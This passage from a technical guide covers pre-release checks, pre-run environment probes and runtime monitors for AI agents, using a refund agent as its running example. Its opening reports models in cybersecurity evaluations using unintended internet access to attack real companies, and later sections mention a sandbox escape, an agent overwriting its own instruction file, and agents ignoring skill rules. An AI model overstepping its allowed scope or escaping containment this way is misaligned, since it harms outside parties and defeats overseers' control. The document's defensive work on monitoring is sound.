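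Internet access was in G but not in N. It wasn't in F either, because the prompts presented the boundary as a fact and never told the model to stay inside it. In two of the incidents, the models also lacked access they needed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how they had trouble reaching the fictional target and then found real systems online, using internet access that nobody meant to give them.

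Anyone who read the prompts could have noticed that they set no limits on where to search. Comparing the prompts with the network settings might also have exposed the false statement, if the settings showed the open connection and one person had both documents. Having both was difficult because the prompts were Anthropic's and the environment was Irregular's. Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies, and a source told Sabin that the AI labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

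Looking up names could also have helped because one fictional company shared its name with a real website. Irregular normally checks for such overlaps when it invents a name, but it missed this one because few people knew the site. It now wants to repeat the check before each run, since anyone can register a new domain after the first check.

Neither company knew the connection was open, so their documents would probably have contained the same mistake as the prompt. Someone had to test the connection to find out. Anthropic acknowledges that validating every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A single attempt from the starting machine might not have been enough, because in the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, the model got online with credentials it found during the exercise.

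Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, so earlier runs gave little warning. Thousands of uneventful runs can show that models rarely used a connection, but the connection may still have existed.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In September it revised that view, concluding that the models had reasoned in a biased way about whether the systems were real and had pursued the task recklessly. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but carried on, assuming that the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model and Google's model both stopped once they realised that their targets were real.

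The evidence is most detailed for Mythos 5. When Anthropic showed the outputs from that run one at a time to fresh copies of the model, the copies judged 79% to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly labelled the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. Adding stronger signs of reality to the transcript made the model more likely to acknowledge that the systems might be real, but did not significantly change what it did. It abandoned its original route only when a line stated outright that the host was on the public internet.

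A correct prompt might still have made a difference. These experiments restarted the model partway through a run that had begun with the false statement, so they don't show how it would have behaved with accurate information from the start. A written boundary can also be weak once a run is under way. In the same experiments, a reminder to stay within scope stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

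### Probing the environment before the run

A pre-run probe is a small test of the real environment before the agent starts, similar to the start-up checks that PCHECK runs on configuration settings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what the company now expects of anyone testing its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. By default, the test environment should connect only to the model's own interface, and the tester should verify this before every evaluation. The tester should also confirm that the task is solvable, because agents that can't reach their target tend to look for another way to reach it.

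Anthropic also wants prompts to phrase boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). If the connection is open, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and may lead the model to misread what it finds. The tester still has to close the connection, because the instruction alone would only put internet access into `F ∩ G`.

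The refund agent needs simpler probes. The ones below use test records and assume that the shop has made the repairs described above.

| Claim | Probe | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The login can't change an order's address | Try to change the address on a test order | The database refuses |
| The login can't delete customers | Try to delete a test customer | The database refuses |
| The login can record a refund | Update the status of a test order | The update succeeds |
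| `get_return_status` reports arrivals | Look up a test parcel that staff have marked as received | The tool reports that it arrived |
| The tools can't open outside websites | Request a public page from the machine that runs the tools | The connection fails |

At least one probe should succeed, because if the database is down, every change will fail and the two prohibited actions will seem safely blocked. The probes must also use the agent's own login and run on the same machine as its tools. If an administrator runs them from a laptop, the results will reflect the access of the administrator's account and the laptop's network instead of the agent's.

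Probes test only the routes someone thought to try. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw, which an ordinary connection test would not have revealed. Anthropic therefore asks testers to have the model itself examine the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape. The model works under close human supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox, with instructions to stop and report if it gets out. This would be excessive for an agent that looks up orders and issues refunds, where the fixed probes are probably enough if someone repeats them whenever the login, tools or network settings change.

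## Measuring the checks and deciding what blocks a release

Every check so far produces some false alarms and misses some errors. A team needs a rough idea of how many of each to expect before it lets a checker block a release. Published figures are only a starting point because they come from other people's agents.

### Testing a checker

A team can test a checker on its own agents with three measurements:

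- **Recall, from planted errors.** A tester starts with a setup that someone has confirmed is correct, adds one error and runs the checker. For the repaired refund agent, the tester could misspell a tool's name in the prompt, put the hidden write back into `get_order`, or let the login delete customers again. The share of planted errors that the checker reports is an estimate of its recall.
- **Precision, from a random sample of findings.** Someone investigates each sampled finding in the real project and decides whether it is an error. The sample must be random, because people tend to pick the findings that look interesting.
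- **Misses, from a random sample of passes.** Someone looks for errors in items that the checker accepted. Studies often skip this step because most of the reading turns up nothing.

Planted errors tend to be easier to find than real ones, as they were for one version of DCIChecker. Errors from the project's own history are a harder test. It also helps if the person planting the errors didn't write the checker.

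A sample of passes has to be fairly large. If a reviewer reads 100 passes and finds no errors, the true miss rate could still be about 3%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of 1,000 items with 20 defects. A random sample of 100 would contain about two of them, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. A team can instead sample more heavily where errors are likely, such as in recently edited instructions, and weight the results by the true size of each group.

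### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a checker finds 90% of wrong statements and raises a false alarm on 5% of correct ones. The table shows its results on 1,000 statements for different numbers of wrong statements.

| Wrong statements | Errors found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 0% |

If p is the share of statements that are wrong, r the recall and f the false alarm rate on correct statements, then

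`precision = r × p ÷ (r × p + f × (1 − p))`

The checker is equally good in every row. When errors are rare, there are so many correct statements that even a small false alarm rate produces more false alarms than there are real errors.

Precision therefore falls as a project improves. If the team with 20 wrong statements corrects the 18 that the checker found and runs it again, the 49 false alarms will probably return, with no real errors among them. Someone will have to investigate them all again unless the team recorded dismissing them the first time.

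*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) contains a real case like the one in the last row. Four coding agents completed 168 small programming projects, and code checkers raised 31 findings on the results. The author reviewed the findings without knowing which agent had written the code and judged all 31 to be false alarms. Fourteen of them flagged harmless comparisons of payment identifiers.

### A linter with a proof behind it

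A checker can also raise false alarms because it doesn't see the whole agent. *λ_A* (Liu, 2026) describes a linter for agents' configuration files, which list settings such as the model, system prompt, tools and step limit.

Liu's linter is based on a typed lambda calculus, a small formal language in which everything is a function with declared input and output types. A call to the model becomes a function from text to text, and the agent's loop becomes a function that can call itself at most n times, where n is the step limit. Liu derives the linter's rules from this translation. For example, if the limit is zero, the loop returns its input unchanged, so the agent does nothing. If the agent has no `terminate` tool, the loop can't finish before it reaches the limit.

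Liu ran the linter on 835 configurations from GitHub, and it reported at least one error in 786 of them (94.1%). The most common errors were a missing `terminate` tool (483 cases) and an empty system prompt (282). Two experiments tested whether these errors were real.

For the planted-fault test, Liu took ten working configurations and introduced up to five kinds of fault into each, such as deleting the model or emptying the prompt. The linter found all 42 faults and reported nothing on the ten originals. However, each fault removed or broke exactly the field that one of the rules inspects, so the result shows that the rules work as written, but not that they cover the faults real agents have.

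Liu then sampled 50 reported errors and looked through the projects they came from. Only 27 were real, a precision of 54% (95% interval 40% to 67%). In the other 23 cases, Python code or an environment variable supplied the part missing from the file.

| Reported error | Sampled | Real |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 8 | 6 (75%) |
| Step limit | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Empty system prompt | 28 | 11 (39%) |

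The 54% is only a rough figure for the linter as a whole. The sample left out CrewAI, a framework in which developers define tools in Python, although it accounted for 441 of the 835 configurations. In a later sample that included CrewAI, only 5% of the CrewAI findings were real. The table also lists 14 step-limit errors, while the results for all 835 configurations list only one, so the sample may have come from a different version of the linter.

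Next, Liu added a program that searches the project's Python code for the missing parts. It removed 22 of the 23 false alarms and kept all 27 real errors, which raised precision to 96%. On a larger sample of 175 findings, precision rose from 51% to 100%, although the program also dismissed one of the 90 real errors. Liu judged the CrewAI findings in that sample by how the framework generally works, without inspecting each project, which makes the 100% less certain.

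None of these experiments measures how many real faults the linter misses. The linter reported no error in 49 of the 835 configurations. Someone could read all 49, but Liu doesn't report that anyone did.

### How the proof and the false alarms fit together

Liu also proves a soundness theorem, which guarantees that whenever the linter reports an error in a configuration, the configuration has a defect under the rules of the calculus. A reader might expect such a linter to have no false alarms. But the theorem is about the file, and a team deciding on a release needs to know about the deployed agent:

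- The theorem proves `reported(file) ⇒ defective(file)`.
- The team needs `reported(file) ⇒ defective(agent)`.

The deployed agent consists of the file, Python code, environment variables and the framework's defaults. A file with no system prompt is incomplete, as the theorem guarantees, but the agent still works if the Python code supplies the prompt. So 23 of the 50 sampled errors could be false alarms about the agent without contradicting the theorem.

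The theorem also depends on what counts as a defect. Liu's proof treats an empty system prompt as one because it leaves the agent's behaviour undefined, yet a model without a system prompt can still answer a request. The theorem also covers only the errors the linter reports, so a file with no reported errors may still have defects.

Liu's later version of the linter accounts for the framework. Of the 483 reports of a missing `terminate` tool, it keeps 88 as errors because it finds no other way for the agent to stop. It turns 95 into warnings because a step limit will end the loop, and 300 into notes because the framework handles stopping.

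### What should block a release

A finding should block a release only if it is exact and serious. It is exact if a program compared two definite things, such as a tool's name and the list of tools, and had access to everything that could explain the difference. By this standard, Liu's "no model" error isn't exact when the linter reads only the configuration file, but it may be if the linter also reads the Python code.

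The procedure has four steps:

1. Confirm that the check ran on the version about to be released. A checker that crashed also reports no findings.
2. Block the release if a finding is exact and could affect money, deletion, private data or messages to outsiders.
3. Issue a warning for anything else, including every judgement about meaning. If a warning concerns one of those serious matters, a named person must answer it before the release, and it becomes a block if they confirm the error.
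4. If the team decides to live with a finding, record it as an exception.

Applied to the original refund agent, the procedure gives these results:

| Finding | Exact | Serious | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The login can delete customers, which the task doesn't need | Yes | Yes | Block |
| No tool can establish that a return has arrived | Yes, once someone has written the rule | Yes | Block |
| A model reports that "Never email customers" conflicts with the receipt rule | No | Yes | Warn, and the manager must answer |
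| A note for developers gives an old folder name | Yes | No | Warn |
| A style checker objects to long sentences | No | No | Leave out of the findings |

A missing path shouldn't automatically block a release, since more than half of the missing paths Ghimire and Damian reviewed were false alarms. The team can start a new rule as a warning and let it block releases once a sample of its findings shows that nearly all are real.

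When there are too many warnings to handle at once, it makes sense to start with those about lines that most tasks use. Mehtiyev and colleagues expect stale lines to do the most harm when they concern a shared step, such as the command that tests every fix.

An exception should record the finding, the reason for accepting it, an owner and an expiry date, because a temporary exception can easily become permanent without one. For example, the shop might accept for two weeks that the login can change delivery addresses, to give the database administrator, who owns the exception, time to restrict the login to the status column. The exception should also lapse if anyone changes the login or the instruction it concerns, because the reason for it may no longer hold.

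A blocking check must also stop the release in practice. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the work goes ahead, from a gate, which makes the next step impossible. A team can test which one it has by submitting a version with a planted error and seeing whether the release stops.

### When to check again

Five kinds of change call for a new check:

| Change | What to repeat |
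|---|---|
| Prompt, context file or policy | Lookups, the search for contradictions and gaps, and the policy rules |
| Tool | The comparison of description and code, the policy rules that mention the tool, and the permissions it needs |
| Permission or network setting | The comparison with the task's needs, and the pre-run probes |
| Model | Trial runs on ordinary tasks, and the tests of any checker that uses the model |
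| Repository | Lookups of paths and commands, and the rules about imports |

An edit to a context file should trigger a check of the whole file. The three stale lines that Mehtiyev and colleagues studied remained through 2, 13 and 4 later edits elsewhere in their files, so checking only the edited lines would have missed all three.

Changing the model may change how the agent uses its instructions, even though it doesn't make their file paths wrong. Shepard and Albrecht (2026) found in *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* that instructions refined for one model disrupted another model's work. A scheduled check is also useful because some changes happen without the team doing anything, such as when the owner of a remote MCP server updates a tool.

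### How many real faults such checks could reach

Even an accurate checker finds only the kinds of fault it looks for. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) classifies the faults in 407 closed bug reports about MCP servers. It assigns 419 labels because some reports described more than one fault. The paper doesn't record whether a check could have found each fault in advance, but its counts allow a rough estimate. In the table, the "host" is the program that runs the agent and connects to the server, such as a code editor.

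| Fault | Labels | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's arguments don't match its schema or interface | 21 | Compare schema and code |
| Tool registered wrongly or invisible to the agent | 19 | Look up the tool in the list the agent receives |
| Tool has the wrong permissions | 11 | Compare permissions with the task |
| Host starts the server with a wrong path, variable or setting | 37 | Look up or validate each setting |
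| **Within reach of a static check** | **88 (21%)** | |
| Missing or incompatible software that the server or tool depends on | 57 | Start the server and load each tool |
| Wrong connection settings or login details | 39 | Try to connect |
| **Within reach of a static check or a pre-run probe** | **184 (44%)** | |

These figures are closer to upper limits than to predictions, because the checks may miss some faults. A fault in the schema group may appear only with an unusual input, and a permission fault may arise only when the server passes a user's credentials on to another service. A proper measurement would require running the checks on each project as it was before the repair and counting the faults they find.

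The data also can't show the share for agents as a whole, because Taraghi and colleagues studied only faults in the servers' own code, in fairly popular public Python projects. They didn't cover contradictory prompts or gaps in refund policies. Bug reports also overrepresent faults that people notice. The false description of `get_order` caused no error message, so it might never have led to a report.

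The number of reports also doesn't reliably show how often people encounter a fault. Problems with handling tool responses account for only 18 of the 419 labels, but two-thirds of the developers in a follow-up survey had encountered them. Many of these problems, such as a response too long for the model, depend on what the tool returns during a run.

### Whether a correct file helps the agent

Checks can make a context file accurate without making it useful. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of coding agent and model on 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from projects whose developers had written context files. Success rates were 2.4% higher on average with developer-written files, and 0.5% and 2% lower on the two sets of tasks with files written by a language model, but none of these differences was statistically significant.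 The model-written files raised costs by 20% and 23%, and the developer-written files raised them by up to 19%.

The agents did follow the files. They used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. Overviews of the project's structure didn't help them reach the relevant code sooner.

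Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found that OpenAI's Codex worked faster with an AGENTS.md file. They gave it 124 tasks from ten projects, with and without the project's file. With the file, the median time fell from 99 to 70 seconds and the median amount of text the model produced fell by 17%. They inspected 50 tasks for obviously incomplete work but didn't otherwise test whether the code was correct. The two studies therefore don't conflict about success, but they found opposite effects on effort. This study used only small changes to at most five files, which may partly explain the difference.

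Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested two agents on 17 tasks and found that context files had no measurable effect on correctness, though the study was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. The failures that came closest to passing were due to design or coding mistakes, which no fact in a context file would have prevented. One file warned that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes, and with that warning Claude Code ran the suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, though this comparison covers only a few tasks.

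How someone writes the file may matter more than whether there is one. Shepard and Albrecht had a model try to fix invented bugs and revise the instructions after each failure. On a standard set of real bugs, a small open model solved 33.0% with the revised instructions, 28.3% with the original ones and 25.5% with none. The revised instructions helped the agent produce a usable fix more often, but those fixes were no more likely to be correct.

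Success rates can also fail to show whether a rule achieved its purpose. In *Precedent or Intent?* (2026), the existing code followed one convention, but the developers wanted another. Agents adopted the new convention in 59 of 60 runs with a written rule and in none of 60 without guidance. Nearly all the runs passed the tests with or without the rule, so test results alone would have suggested that it had no effect.

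An instruction file can do harm even if everything it names exists. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, a 278-word rules file cut Codex CLI's average pass rate from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other three agents' rates moved by less than 2.5 points. One line required a special key on any request that a program might send twice, such as a payment, and another told agents to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. Codex CLI made parts of the program require the key where the task hadn't asked for it, and the tests failed because their requests didn't include one.

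A passed check is therefore no evidence that a file helps. To find out, a team has to run the same tasks with and without the file. Khatri estimates that detecting a ten-point difference in success would take about 120 to 200 tasks, which is more than most teams can manage. Testing whether one line changes the behaviour it targets takes far fewer runs. The shop could give the refund agent 20 invented requests with the receipt instruction and the same 20 without it, then count the receipts in each set.

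## What only runtime monitoring can catch

Two rows of the refund agent's matrix are still unchecked. Row 7 limits refunds to $200 per customer per day, so checking it requires knowing how much the shop has already refunded the customer that day. Row 8 requires the agent to be gentle with upset customers, which can only be judged from what it writes to them. This information doesn't exist before the agent runs, so both rows need a runtime monitor.

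The table lists eight kinds of error that can remain after a setup has passed every earlier check. The examples assume the shop has made the repairs described so far, including the new `get_return_status` tool.

| Kind of error | Example | Why no earlier comparison settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | The agent refunds $90 for an item that cost $60 | The price depends on which order the customer names |
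| Wrong order of actions | The agent issues a refund and then looks up the return | Both calls are allowed, and the model chooses their order |
| Running total | One customer gets three refunds of $80 in a day | Each refund is under the limit |
| Expired fact | Staff correct a wrongly scanned parcel after the agent has looked it up | The warehouse record changed during the conversation |
| Change after the check | An update to the email service adds advertising to every receipt | The reviewer read the older version |
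| Text or code the agent writes for itself | The agent saves a note that a regular customer needs no return check | The note didn't exist yet |
| Misleading content | A customer's message includes a forged approval from the manager | Nobody has received the message yet |
| Disobedience | The agent skips the return check that its instructions require | The instructions, tools and permissions all agree |

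A static check can still narrow down some of these problems. For instance, it can show that customers' messages reach a model that can issue refunds, but not what the messages will say.

### Facts that appear or expire during a run

A tool call can match its schema and still fail because it uses an outdated order number or updates a record that doesn't exist yet. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by replaying agents' runs up to the first call that could not execute. When GPT-5.4 wrote a plan and followed it unchecked, it completed 94% of 200 function-calling tasks, but only 47% of its runs consisted entirely of calls that could execute. When a language model first checked the plan against the tool schemas, the stated preconditions and a summary of the current state, the share of fully executable runs rose to 94%. This check happens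 before the first tool call, but it needs the user's request, so a team can't do it before release.

To enforce rules about order or totals, a monitor must keep a record of earlier calls. In Barke and Murali's refund example, the monitor keeps one list of established facts and another of pending duties. "Verify the return before the refund" stays on the pending list until a matching event appears. Marron uses an event log that only the runtime system can write to, based on the actual results of calls, so an agent can't satisfy a condition by inventing a customer number. Conditions on this log can also compare totals, such as requiring a program to release as many cloud machines as it started. Classical temporal logics, the usual formal languages for rules about order, cannot express that requirement.

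Some facts also go out of date faster than others. Barke and Murali describe a calendar agent that checks someone's availability early in a conversation and books the meeting much later, when the answer may have changed. Marron's example, a user's approval of a payment, is safer because the log records a past event that nothing outside can alter between the check and the transfer. Row 5 of the refund agent depends on the current state of the warehouse, so the monitor should look up the return again just before the refund. That still leaves a short gap, which the shop can close only by having the refund service check the return and record the refund in a single step.

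### Text and tools that change after the check

An agent can change its instructions after a reviewer has approved them. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent using a Microsoft skill overwrote a project's existing AGENTS.md, although the skill had a rule against overwriting it. A later session that loaded the new file would start from text that nobody had checked. A monitor can flag every write to an instruction file or a memory folder so that the team can rerun the lookups and the search for contradictions before the next session loads the text.

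The static stage can save a fingerprint (a short code that changes whenever the text does) of each tool's name, description and schema. The monitor compares the current fingerprints with the saved ones at the start of each session. If the owner of a remote server changes only its code, the fingerprints will still match, so the team also has to watch what the tool does.

To guard against misleading content, the monitor has to track where each value came from. It can accept an order number from a customer's message, because the shop can look it up, but it should accept a manager's approval only from the system where managers record approvals.

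### Resolving rows 7 and 8

The reviewer can answer one question in row 7 before the agent runs, namely whether any tool can report past refunds. If `get_order` returns the customer's number with the order, the monitor can tell whose refund it is, but no tool reports how much the shop has already refunded that customer today. This gap is an ordinary static finding, and the shop fixes it by letting the monitor read the refund records. The reviewer also asks the manager when the day begins and whether refunds issued by staff count toward the limit.

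The amounts are known only during the run. Before each refund, the monitor tests

`refunded today + refunds in progress + new amount ≤ 200`

for that customer, across all conversations. The middle term covers a customer who asks for $150 in each of two open conversations, the same problem as the simultaneous transfers in AWS's example. The monitor therefore has to reserve the amount in a shared record before it lets the call through, and release the reservation if the refund fails.

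Row 8 has no such formula. Barke and Murali point out that everyday terms change meaning with context, so a "busy intersection" means one thing in rush hour and another at 2 a.m. "Upset" and "gentle" are no easier to define. The manager can make part of the row exact by deciding that any customer who asks for a person gets one. A static check then shows that the agent has no tool for transferring a conversation, and the shop can add that tool.

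For the rest of row 8, a language model can read each reply before it goes out, and staff can read a sample of conversations. The model will sometimes be wrong, so it should send doubtful replies to a person instead of rejecting them. The shop should first compare the model's verdicts with the staff's on a sample of past replies. The monitor also needs access to the agent's chat messages, which a log of tool calls would leave out.

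### What theory allows each method to do

Part of the limit on checking beforehand is mathematical. By Rice's theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, no general procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it behaves in a given way, unless all programs do or none do. For example, no procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever delete a customer record.

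A checker can still be useful if its only mistakes are false alarms. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), give the example of accepting only programs that eventually stop. No checker can do this exactly, but one could accept only programs that stop within 100 steps, which would mean rejecting slower programs that also stop. A warning that some path leads to a refund without a return check can likewise be a false alarm, because the agent may never take that path.

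A runtime monitor can enforce some rules that a static check can't, because it doesn't have to predict far ahead. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a rule that a program must never write to a disk's boot sector. No static check can decide for every program whether it will obey this rule, but a monitor can wait until a program is about to write there and step in. They also prove that a monitor with the same information as a static check can enforce every rule the check can, since it can run that check when the program loads. They still see reasons to check early, because a static check doesn't slow the program down and leaves no half-finished work to undo.

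Monitors have limits of their own. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it only watches the steps so far and stops the run when the next step would break a rule. The answer is that it can enforce only safety properties, rules of the form "this bad thing never happens", where any violation shows up after a finite number of steps. Telling the program that a step was refused, so that it can try another, does not enlarge this set. Several kinds of rule fall outside it:

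- **Duties to act.** Once a customer has paid, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but it can't make the seller deliver. The refund agent's receipts are a duty of this kind, though a monitor can hold back the next refund until the last receipt has gone out.
- **Deadlines on the clock.** A monitor can't stop time. It can report that a receipt is ten minutes late, but by then the agent has already missed the deadline. A deadline measured in the agent's own steps is enforceable, because the monitor can stop the steps.
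- **Comparisons between possible runs.** The shop may want refunds not to depend on the staff's private notes about a customer. One conversation can't show whether they did, because the answer depends on what the agent would have done with different notes.

A monitor that can also act, for example by sending the receipt itself, can enforce some of the duties. For the private notes, Hamlen and colleagues suggest changing the program before it runs instead. In their example, a directory contains a file whose existence must stay secret. A monitor can't decide whether a program has reacted to the file, but the program can be rewritten so that the directory listing it receives omits the file. The shop can do the same by removing the notes from what `get_order` returns, and a static check can confirm that the field is gone.

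### What changes with a language model inside

Schneider's result applies to agents with little change, because it concerns only the sequence of steps and not what produces them. But it assumes that a program can decide each condition exactly, as it can for "the return status is received". A condition like "the customer is upset" breaks this assumption if a language model decides it, because the model may give different answers for the same message.

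The results about static checks assume a program whose text is fixed and can be inspected, so they apply to the harness and the tools, which are ordinary programs. The model, by contrast, does a finite amount of computation for each request, so the main obstacle to checking it is practical. Nobody can predict from its weights how it will respond to every possible message.

Checkers usually get around this by assuming that the model might request any call at any time. If the setup has only a handful of tools and a gate that remembers a few yes-or-no facts, a program can then list every state the agent could reach. The list is complete under that assumption, but it doesn't show how likely each state is, and it becomes outdated if the agent rewrites its own instructions or code.

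Barke and Murali add that the same run can be recorded in more than one way. Suppose a rule forbids acquiring a resource twice without releasing it in between, and an agent acquires a resource and hands it to a helper agent. The run complies if the log records the release before the helper starts, but breaks the rule if the log records it after the helper finishes. Someone therefore has to define each event before the monitor is used.

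### Enforcing context-file rules while a coding agent works

Sharma's ContextCov, which turns context files into executable checks, uses three kinds of check:

- **Commands.** For each watched command, such as `npm`, ContextCov places a stand-in program ahead of the real one in the list of folders that the shell searches. The stand-in inspects the arguments, then either passes them to the real program or refuses with an error that quotes the rule.
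- **Code patterns.** A program parses the source files and looks for forbidden constructions.
- **Structure.** Another program searches the project's import graph for forbidden dependencies and misplaced files. Where a language model has to interpret a rule, its verdict is only a warning.

Only the command checks have to run while the agent is working. The other two inspect files, so they could also run before each commit. An agent that called `npm` by its full path would bypass the command's stand-in, so Sharma presents ContextCov as protection against a well-meaning agent's mistakes, not against an attacker.

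In the experiment, GPT-5.2 attempted 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 Python projects, always with the project's AGENTS.md in its context. It worked under three conditions: no feedback, comments from a second model that reviewed its changes against AGENTS.md, and error reports from ContextCov. Both kinds of feedback stopped after five rounds.

| | No feedback | Review by a model | ContextCov |
|---|---|---|---|
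| Final changes with no recorded violation | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Bugs fixed | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Average time per task | 328 seconds | 461 seconds | 422 seconds |

The left-hand column roughly measures how often the agent broke rules it had been given. The checks flagged a third of its final changes for breaking at least one. With ContextCov, every remaining violation concerned a code pattern, not a command or the project's structure.

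The 88.3% figure is generous because the same checks gave the agent feedback and graded its final changes. Some of the checks were also wrong. Annotators rejected about one in six of the violations in Sharma's sample, so the agent may sometimes have complied with a misreading of the file.

The 50.3% is also doubtful because Sharma reports exactly the same results, 151 clean changes and an average of 1.01 violations, for the reviewing model's own verdicts on that group. The figure may have come from the reviewing model rather than the checks, so the 67.0% is the safer comparison. The number of bugs fixed is better evidence, because the benchmark's own tests determine it. ContextCov's gain over no feedback was statistically significant (p = 0.031), though Sharma did not correct for making three comparisons. At the least, enforcing the rules did not stop the agent from fixing bugs.

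### Checking skills against recorded actions

VIGIL, the monitor that Li and colleagues built, checks rules that span several calls. It records each call as an event with a name, arguments, a success or failure status and part of the output. A language model translates the skill's written rules into formal statements such as "never X", "X only after Y" and "Y must follow X". A solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical statements can all be true, then tests the translated rules against the events.

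The statements can also require two events to concern the same thing. In one run, an agent processed dashcam video to find moving objects. It estimated the camera's own motion and used the estimate to mark the objects. The rules required it to validate the estimate before using it, but it validated the final output instead. Each call was fine on its own and the log contained a validation, so finding the violation required checking what had been validated.

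Li and colleagues tested VIGIL and three alternatives on 152 recorded runs, of which 72 broke a rule and 80 did not.

| Method | Violations caught, of 72 | False alarms, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| A language model that reads the whole run | 48 | 5 |
| Progent, which lists the permitted calls | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec, which applies rules to one pending call at a time | 34 | 12 |

VIGIL's F1 lead over the best alternative shrank to 0.3 points or less on two other benchmarks, where a single call usually reveals the violation. Its advantage seems to come mainly from relating events to each other.

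The 69 of 72 figure applies only to violations that are visible in the log. The researchers counted a run as a violation only if the log showed both the broken rule and the events responsible, and they discarded unclear cases. False alarms also matter more than the table suggests, because nearly half of the test runs broke a rule. If only 5% of a team's runs did, about two in three alarms would be false at the same error rates. One false alarm arose because the translation dropped a word, which turned a rule about bulk changes to a calendar into a rule about any change. VIGIL then flagged the agent for moving a single meeting. A reviewer could have caught this before any run by comparing the formal statement with the original sentence.

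Li and colleagues also applied VIGIL to 216 runs with published skills, replacing outside commands with stand-ins that only logged the calls. They confirmed 34 of VIGIL's 44 alerts but don't report how many violations it missed. In one case, a Databricks skill required the agent to stop if the company's command-line program was missing or older than a certain version, but the agent continued after the version check failed.

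Other alerts came from faults in the instructions. An example in Cloudflare's skills passed a secret through the command line, which a rule in the same bundle prohibited. NVIDIA's instructions for a computing cluster set no limit on retries, so the agent kept resubmitting failed jobs, and NVIDIA acknowledged the problem. The first fault is a contradiction and the second is a missing case, both of which a reviewer looks for in the text. Monitoring alerts should therefore go to whoever maintains the instructions as well as whoever runs the agent.

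### Handing the open duties to the monitor

VIGIL took an average of 4.4 seconds per run, and the language model's translation accounted for more than 90% of that. Li and colleagues suggest storing the translated rules and reusing them. A team with a traceability matrix can prepare the rules before the first run, when someone has time to review them.

For each row the static checks could not settle, the reviewer hands over the duty, the events to log, the condition to test and the response if the condition fails. The list for the refund agent could look like the one below, with row 2 in its repaired form (one receipt per refund and no other email).

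| Row | Duty | Events to log | Condition | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Send a receipt | Completed refunds, sent emails | Each refund has a receipt within ten minutes | Alert staff |
| 2 | Send no other email | Requests to send email | The email matches a completed refund that has no receipt yet | Block |
| 4 | Identify the customer first | Results of `find_customer`, all other calls | An earlier lookup succeeded, and the order belongs to that customer | Block |
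| 5 | Refund only after the return | Results of `get_return_status`, refund requests | A lookup made just before the refund shows that this order has arrived | Block, then look it up again |
| 7 | Stay within $200 a day | Refund requests in all conversations | The total, including refunds in progress, is at most $200 | Block and pass to staff |
| 8 | Be gentle | Every message to a customer | The reviewing model does not flag the reply | Hold for a person to read |

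Row 2 needs two entries because a monitor can block a forbidden email but can only detect that a required one was never sent. The condition for row 4 adds a requirement that the original sentence didn't include, that the order must belong to the identified customer. The reviewer should confirm such additions with the manager, since the monitor will enforce them literally.

A monitor's response should depend on whether the agent's action can be undone. Barke and Murali distinguish wrong turns, such as relying on an outdated fact, from irreversible steps, such as sending an email or disclosing private information. After a wrong turn, the monitor can prompt the agent to refresh the fact and try again, but it has to intervene before an irreversible step. The gate in *NOMOS* can refuse a call before it takes effect, and it greatly reduced policy violations in both customer-service domains.

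### Harmful acts that the log leaves out

A monitor can apply its rules only to the events it records. Barke and Murali imagine an email agent with a rule about which messages it may answer, and a monitor that records only reading and sending. The agent reads a message, leaks a password and sends a permitted reply. The monitor raises no alarm because it has no event for the leak. Schneider similarly warns that a rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if "send" covers every way of sending a message, including obscure ones deep inside the system.

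One of VIGIL's three misses had this cause. A skill required the agent to verify an archive before deleting the original file. The agent ran a script called `secure_archive.py`, which wrote an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original, but the log showed only one call to a script. Similarly, the original refund agent's `get_order` tool marked orders as reviewed, and a log of tool calls would have recorded an ordinary lookup each time. No rule about tool calls would have exposed that write, but comparing the tool's description with its code did.

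Hamlen and colleagues distinguish monitors that lack the computing power to detect a violation from monitors that never receive the relevant events. A better algorithm helps only in the first case. This problem is the second kind, so the team has to record more, preferably at a point that every route passes through. A database log includes the review mark whichever tool wrote it, and a network log records connections to outside systems even when the prompt says there is no internet access, as in the security tests that reached real companies.

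Barke and Murali also suggest forbidding everything the rules don't explicitly allow. If the email agent may only read and reply, the monitor will flag a separate action that leaks a password. But it won't detect a password in a permitted reply unless it inspects the reply's text.

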